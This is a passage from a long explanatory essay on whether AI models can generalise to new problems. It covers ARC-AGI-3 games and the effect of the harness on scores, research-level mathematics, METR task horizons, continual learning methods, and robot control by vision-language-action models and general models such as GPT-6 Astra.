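ARC Prize suspects that some of this skill also came from training on similar puzzles, perhaps without developers intending it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could happen. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, even a secret test puzzle will probably resemble one from training. As evidence, ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle with numbers in place of colours. In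 its reasoning, the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt hadn't explained the code. Its training had evidently included such puzzles, but this doesn't show how much they helped.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Quick reactions don't help, because the game waits for each move.

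For example, one key might move a small block that pushes any ball it hits. A player might notice this, guess that the ball belongs in a hole at the edge, and plan a route. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Players need only what the designers consider basic human knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

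The designers checked that a program pressing keys at random a million times couldn't beat any level except the introductory one. To check for novelty, they also wrote programs to solve the games. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, so a system that wins by trying everything still scores badly. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action.

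### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The best scores rose very quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, which rescored the launch results, and the second from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The other two come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

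A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features the model's developer designed.

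Memory greatly affected the model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

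The Provider Adapter gives a model no information about the games, and people who play them can also remember what they were just thinking. So the 99.9% seems the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn a new game, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. It also matters that engineers had to build this memory. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses.

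The newest scores show the same gap. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, without naming the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score came from a provider adapter and that the model scored 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on that harness, 81.2%.

### What the games measure

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had worked out how a game behaves, it played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even winning AI systems would need much more exploration than people.

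This is a real success, but it meets only part of Chollet's standard. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience inside the game but leaves out priors. A person and a model may both need 40 moves after very different amounts of preparation. The test can't rule out that developers trained their models on thousands of similar games. Anthropic didn't explain the jump to 30%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists specially labelled data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

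Scores on the older puzzles are also a poor guide to scores on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, got 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in September but 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of its puzzle-solving skill may be specific to puzzles, although a poor harness could also have lowered its score on the games. The first score on any such test is probably the most informative, because developers have not yet had time to practise for it.

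### New mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 tests models on unfamiliar problems in a familiar subject, mathematics. The problems are research-level and mostly unpublished, and a computer can check the answers. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then solved all but one of the problems, and later solved the last one, as QbitAI reported in September 2026 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

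OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, though Epoch AI withholds some. That access can't explain the high score of Claude Fable 5, a competitor's model. The results are strong evidence that models can solve problems nobody has shown them. But mathematics is ideal for pretraining because so much of it is written down, and for reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically.

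METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, asks how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and then fits a curve to the model's successes:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long.

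In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and METR said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust.

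The tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two days of work in any office job. Long tasks can also be familiar. Moving a large program to a new database may take days, but programmers have described almost all of the steps many times. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes only a few minutes and may be unlike anything the player has seen. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of breadth and reliability than of the ability to learn new skills.

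### What mixed training can prove

Astra had no body, yet it learned games that involve moving objects and simple physics. If working out unfamiliar rules required bodily experience, Astra should have failed. This counts against the claim that general intelligence in Chollet's sense requires a body, at least for turn-based problems on a grid. Someone who includes physical skills in general intelligence can reasonably object that the games don't test them.

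The results give much less support to the view that a fixed dataset is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Engineers also designed the network, the exercises and the memory. During the test, the model acted and observed the effects. Its success shows that this combination works, but not which parts were necessary.

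Researchers would have to remove one ingredient at a time to find out which ones help these systems solve unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize offers a rough comparison, reporting that as of March 2026 the latest models without a reasoning stage still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. But the reasoning stage adds both further training and more computation for each answer, and either could explain why models with that stage do better.

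DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model, R1, offers a more direct comparison. The company trained one copy of a pretrained model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, and another only to imitate about 800,000 recorded examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. On a mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47% and the second 72.6%. A model can therefore learn from a fixed dataset much of what another system learned by trial and error, though R1 had to do that learning first.

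CompressARC, a small program by Isaac Liao and a colleague, uses almost no curated data. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, to find the shortest description that fits the examples. ARC Prize reports that it solved roughly 20% to 34% of the puzzles in different parts of ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built useful assumptions about grids into the network, supplying the prior that evolution supplies in people, but the program is not a general learner because it was built for grids.

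ARC Prize remains cautious after Astra's success. In an April paper, it said that AI reasoning depends on how well the training data covers a subject, whereas human reasoning doesn't. The claim about humans seems too strong, since people also reason much better about subjects they know. In September, ARC Prize called Astra a step towards generalisation but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world often has neither. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require inventing new ideas.

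ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't moving the goalposts. Its failed prediction about exploration is a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that even the test's designers can't reliably tell which abilities will remain difficult.

### Learning that lasts

When the game is over, Astra's weights are the same as before. Whether this counts as learning depends on two things that people often run together, namely where the change happens and how long it lasts:

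| What changes | For one task | Permanently |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model can read | Context window | Saved notes and files |
| The weights | Test-time training | Continual learning |

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. In test-time training, developers adjust a model's weights for a single task and then discard the changes. The winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions used this method. Continual learning changes the weights permanently, as practice changes a brain.

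A network that trains on something new often loses what it learned before, a well-known obstacle to continual learning called catastrophic forgetting. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a network can also become worse at learning after enough new tasks.

Researchers gave neural networks thousands of small tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as teapots and lizards. A network got up to 89% right on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The networks had changed in ways that made learning difficult, even though the later tasks were no harder. Their weights had grown large, and many of their units (artificial neurons) had stopped responding to anything or had come to duplicate one another.

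The remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. A running average tracks the usefulness u of each unit i:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\, u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here h_i is the unit's output, w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and η, which is slightly less than 1, makes the average change slowly. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or its outgoing weights are small. The method gives such a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't initially affect the network's output. Because the new unit starts with a score of zero, the method exempts it from replacement for a while. With a replacement rate of one in 10,000, a layer of 500 units gets a new one about every 20 steps.

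Networks trained with this method kept learning well through thousands of tasks. The method also helped a simulated ant keep learning to walk as the friction of the floor changed. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a steady source of random variation in addition to ordinary training. This adds something like mutation and selection to a single network's training. But their networks were tiny compared with an LLM, and an LLM that is updated only a few times may never lose enough plasticity for it to be a problem. The method also doesn't prevent forgetting.

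Several experiments with language models have since made progress on lasting learning:

- In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented SEAL, in which a model learns to write its own training material. After reading a passage, it writes down what follows from it and trains on the result. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without seeing it again, was 47%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Repeated updates still damaged what it had learned from earlier passages.
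- Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced this damage in the same year by giving a model a large memory layer and updating only the slots most specific to the new facts. Learning those facts lowered the model's score on older questions by 11%. Ordinary training that taught it the facts equally well lowered the score by 89%.
- In 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. With a demonstration in its context, the model does a task better, and they trained the same model to give those better answers without the demonstration. One model learned several skills in succession this way without losing the earlier ones.

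The third method turns temporary learning in the context window into lasting changes to the weights, which is close to what critics of LLMs say is missing. But all three experiments used small models and short sequences of lessons, not months of varied work.

### Whether notes are enough

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because people can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. Patel had made a similar case that June by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one wrong note and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched a saxophone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Sutton and Javed also want a model's weights to keep changing, because they think the world is too big for any agent to finish learning about it.

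Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a February 2026 interview with Patel that continual learning might prove unnecessary. His reasons were that training already gives models very broad knowledge and that a context of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks.

The ARC-AGI-3 results give his reply some support. Better context management raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and even in the Standard harness it kept precise notes in a shorthand it had invented for the games. Good notes may be all a model needs for a job that consists mainly of facts and procedures, such as handling a company's invoices. They are less promising for a skill like playing the saxophone, which even an expert can't fully put into words. A few minutes of play also doesn't test whether a model can pick out the notes that matter after a year, when there are too many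 to read at once.

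## Whether models trained on web data can control a body

Playing the saxophone is hard to describe partly because much of the skill is in the fingers and the breath. The same is true of tying a shoelace or taking a full glass from a crowded shelf, which most adults do without thinking. If general intelligence means being able to do a broad range of tasks, including physical ones, then a model trained on web data must also be able to control a body to qualify.

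### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals are extremely good at seeing and moving because natural selection has been improving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and with effort, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at reasoning to match them. Brooks's 1991 argument for starting with simple robots rests on the same observation.

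Moravec's paradox predicts that systems trained on human records will learn abstract skills before physical ones. People write a lot about what they find difficult and very little about how they move their fingers. So far the prediction has been roughly right. GPT-6 Astra has solved research-level mathematics problems, but in a simulated test it failed all 50 attempts to put tubes into a rack.

A skill's evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation, though. Walking is much older than handling tools, yet robots have learned it more easily. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, says that simulated practice works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because small errors in the simulated friction can make a real robot drop things. So the supply of good training data also seems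 to matter.

### How a model turns images into movements

The first robots that used LLMs handled planning and movement with separate software. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022 in which an LLM broke "clean up the spill" into steps such as "obtain a rag". The LLM could identify a placemat as a poor substitute for a rag, but other software had to move the arm.

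A vision-language-action model does both jobs. Developers take a model pretrained on web text and images and train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. If the instruction is "put the glass in the sink", the model then works like this:

1. It divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch, and each word of the instruction, into a vector.
2. It processes all the vectors together, so the word "glass" can be linked with the patches that show the glass.
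3. It outputs numbers for the gripper's next movement, such as how far to move in each direction, how much to rotate and whether to close.
4. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

Google's RT-2, released in 2023, was the first model of this kind, and it produced these numbers as if they were text. Its developers divided the range of each quantity into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres either way, one step is about 0.8 millimetres. The training objective could then stay the same as in pretraining, with movements in place of words. But the largest version could send only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

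π0, a later model from the company Physical Intelligence, plans a whole second of movement at once. Call the demonstrated movements A and a list of random numbers of the same length ε. Training mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and the network v has to work out which way leads from the noise to the movements. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = \big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\rVert^2, \qquad A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

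where o stands for the images, the instruction and the current position of the joints. To act, the robot starts with pure noise and follows v in a few small steps until it has a smooth movement. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the robot can go to the left or the right of a vase instead of averaging the two and hitting it. According to Understanding Robots, π0 needs only 73 milliseconds for each second of movement.

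Such a model learns from web pretraining what things are and what people usually want done with them. When someone asked an RT-2 robot to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. In unfamiliar situations RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without web pretraining. But RT-2's developers found that it learned no new movements from the web and could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects.

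### Getting by with little robot data

Much of the research since then has tried to find out how little robot data is enough. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on web data, recordings from several kinds of robot, and a small share of recordings from robots working in homes. Gemini Robotics is Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model. Meta first trained V-JEPA 2, a video model with a joint-embedding architecture, to predict hidden parts of videos, then added robot data.

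| Model | Robot data | Test | Result | New setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | 130,000 demonstrations | Simple tasks with unfamiliar objects and scenes | 62% success | Yes |
| π0.5 (2025) | About 400 hours from home robots, plus data from other robots | Tidying kitchens and bedrooms | About as good as a model trained in the test home | Yes, unfamiliar homes |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Thousands of hours, then up to 100 demonstrations per task | Eight short tasks | Over 70% success on seven | No, trained on these tasks |
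| Gemini Robotics, specialised | The same, then 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task | Long tasks such as packing a lunch box | 79% success on average | No, trained on these tasks |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Less than 62 hours | Picking up a cup or box and moving it | 65% to 80% success | Yes, two unfamiliar labs |

V-JEPA 2 is the clearest case of a model learning mostly from video. It trained on more than a million hours of video, over 16,000 times as much as its robot data. To plan, it compares the predicted results of hundreds of possible movements with a picture of the goal, which takes about 16 seconds for each action. The researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and they had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. So the model learned a good deal from video about how scenes change, but people still did part of the planning.

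Variety seems to matter more than the number of demonstrations. In a 2024 study with hand-held grippers, Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that performance in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places, though a household has thousands of tasks.

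Models trained on human video also improve steadily with more data. In 2026, Nvidia's EgoScale project trained a model on about 20,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore while using their hands. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's prediction error by a similar amount, and versions with lower error performed better on a real robot hand. The model still needed some data from the robot, because human video doesn't record which commands the robot's motors should receive.

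### General models as robot controllers

Researchers have also connected ordinary chatbots to robots without training them for it. GPT-4 could already choose a robot arm's movements when separate models found the objects, but direct control remained unreliable. Anthropic gave its models several ways to control a robot, from setting each motor's force to steering a controller that already handled walking. On a well-known set of robot arm tasks, the best general model succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts at direct control, compared with 86% for a specialised model.

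GPT-6 Astra did far better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. At each turn, Astra saw three camera images and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary path-planning software, with no learning in it, moved the joints. Over 2,100 attempts, Astra succeeded more often than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. DM0.5 was the best of those:

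| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra's strengths and weaknesses are close to what Moravec's paradox predicts. It arranged number blocks to make the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised model exceeded 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It poured liquid into a cup in only 4% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best specialised model.

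The comparison isn't perfectly fair. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models didn't. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no robot training, but its original training data may have included robot recordings. The path-planning software alone doesn't explain Astra's results, because other general models did very badly with the same controls. GPT-5.5, for example, succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts.

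Astra has also beaten specialised models in other simulated tests. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), it completed 46.7% of tasks under direct control, more than a version of π0.5 trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the kind of work in the test. In Nvidia's RoboLab-120 test, Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Each success cost about $36, or about $2 with a simpler setup that succeeded 66.3% of the time. Even the simpler setup took nearly 19 seconds to choose each action, too slow to catch a tipping glass, whereas specialised models take milliseconds.

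There is less evidence from real robots. Robocurve, which tests AI models on physical robot arms, had them put a block into a bowl. Its co-founder told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. So the improvement isn't confined to simulation, though this was only one simple task.

General models did less well in the newest test, whose results the company Artificial Analysis published on 25 November 2026. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, and that the winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. When they managed to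 move a box, they pressed it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software around the model greatly affects its performance. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of Astra as a robot controller, cites similar findings for Claude models. When Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Some of the model's apparent clumsiness therefore comes from limitations in the software that connects it to the robot.

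### Whether other data can replace robot experience

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in "The Sporks of AGI" (2025) that models can't learn to control a body well from substitutes for robot data. Developers use simulations, videos of people and hand-held grippers because robot data is expensive. Levine compares these substitutes to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

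Levine argues that substitute data helps only with behaviour that meets three conditions: it works on the real robot, the substitute can show it, and the model can't distinguish the substitute from the real thing. As models become more capable, they detect more differences, such as a human hand where the gripper should be, so less behaviour meets the third condition. Developers can hide the differences, for example by painting over the hand, but this also hides information the model could have used. Levine still welcomes such data as a supplement.

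The third condition seems too strict. A model can easily tell French from English, yet it can use a fact it read in one language to answer in the other. One of Levine's readers made a similar comparison in the comments and suggested that robot data lacks variety above all. Another pointed out that tennis players improve mostly through drills, which are substitutes for real matches.

Goldberg argues that robots have too little training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a leading vision-language model, while the largest set of recordings from remotely controlled robots that he knew of in August 2025 amounted to about one year. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it. To gather enough data sooner, he recommends combining learning with conventional engineering to get robots working now,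 and then training on what they record. Over four years, package-sorting robots from his company Ambi Robotics collected 22 years of data this way.

The figure of 100,000 years assumes that robots need as much robot data as chatbots need text. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, says he once believed something like this and expected home robots to need millions of hours of remote control in customers' homes. He now thinks a model can learn general competence from other data and needs only a little from the robot it will control. By his rough count, robotics companies train on millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, and tens of thousands of hours, or only about 1 to 10 years, from remotely controlled robots. The final demonstrations for a particular robot can take less than ten hours.

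π0.5 and V-JEPA 2 both support Jang's view that a little robot data goes a long way, at least for tidying up and moving cups. Neither tests whether the same method will work for fine finger movements. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that it won't as long as developers rely on video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and needed about four times as long.

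Brooks also explains that text, speech and images were easier because people had already invented ways to record and transmit them, from writing to the telephone. Those inventions preserve what a human needs to understand the message. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so there is no archive of it for a model to train on.

But lack of touch doesn't explain all of Astra's failures. Vision-language-action models generally have no sense of touch either, yet the best of them built the tower in most attempts. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match, so touch may matter most for speed and for delicate work, which probably includes loading a dishwasher without breaking anything. When Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, seven still broke it at least once.

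LeCun sees machines' lack of physical skills as further evidence that LLMs won't lead to real intelligence. He has often said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot can clear a dinner table as a child can. His point about household robots still largely holds, but the one about driving is weaker, since Waymo runs robot taxis in several American cities, with people helping remotely in unfamiliar situations. Those cars needed far more than 20 hours of practice, but a teenager has also spent about 17 years watching things move before learning to drive.

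Forecasts differ accordingly. Jang expects the first general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027 but not to be very useful. Levine gave 2030 on the Dwarkesh Podcast as his median estimate for robots that run a household on their own. Brooks thinks even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from being profitable.

### What poor dexterity would show

Weak muscles limit what the children with spinal muscular atrophy can do, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for it. Astra, however, controlled working arms and still couldn't do things that other models did in the same test. The obvious difference is that those models had trained on robot movements. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether the cause was a lack of physical knowledge, poor vision or awkward controls.

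Under Chollet's definition, a model's intelligence depends on how quickly it could make up for the missing data. Early evidence for Astra is discouraging, since its overall success rate fell when Zhang and colleagues showed it one successful demonstration of a task. In August 2026, the companies Generalist and Skild demonstrated specialised models that could do a task after a single human demonstration. Generalist attributes this ability to large amounts of physical data. Learning new movements quickly may therefore require having learned many others first.

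People who think curated data is enough can say that dexterity is another skill for which the right dataset hasn't been collected yet. Recordings of remotely controlled robots are curated data too, because people choose the tasks and perform them. If training on enough of these recordings, with touch included, produced a robot that could do any household job, then curated data would be enough for learning to control a body, although web data alone wouldn't have been.

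Those who emphasise evolution can point to how little practice children need. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or less than two years of continuous experience, which is about the size of the robot dataset that Goldberg considered hopelessly small. Yet she can dress herself and pour a drink. Her inherited reflexes and sense of touch probably explain much of her advantage over robots. But engineers can build in some of this by hand, as they did with the path-planning software in Astra's test.

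People who think intelligence needs a body can reasonably argue that a system that can't load a washing machine doesn't yet have the breadth of a typical adult. They also take a model's clumsiness as a sign that something is missing from its thinking, which is hard to reconcile with its results in mathematics. To support this second claim, they would have to show that a model's physical ignorance causes mistakes in reasoning about other things, and the robot tests don't measure that.

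Some direct evidence supports the view that a learner needs its own experience. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that letting a robot practise, with people correcting some of its mistakes, more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of its hardest tasks. One robot then made espresso for 13 hours. But the robot's model had already been pretrained on recorded data, so practice improved a skill it had begun to learn from that data.

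Practice is also harder to automate for robots than for programming, where a computer can run the tests after every change. A robot that has put a pot on a stove needs a way to check whether the pot is stable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, reports that the best of 13 automatic judges scored only 0.77 at telling success from failure in such tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A robot that learned from such a judge would often be rewarded for placing a pot that was about to fall.
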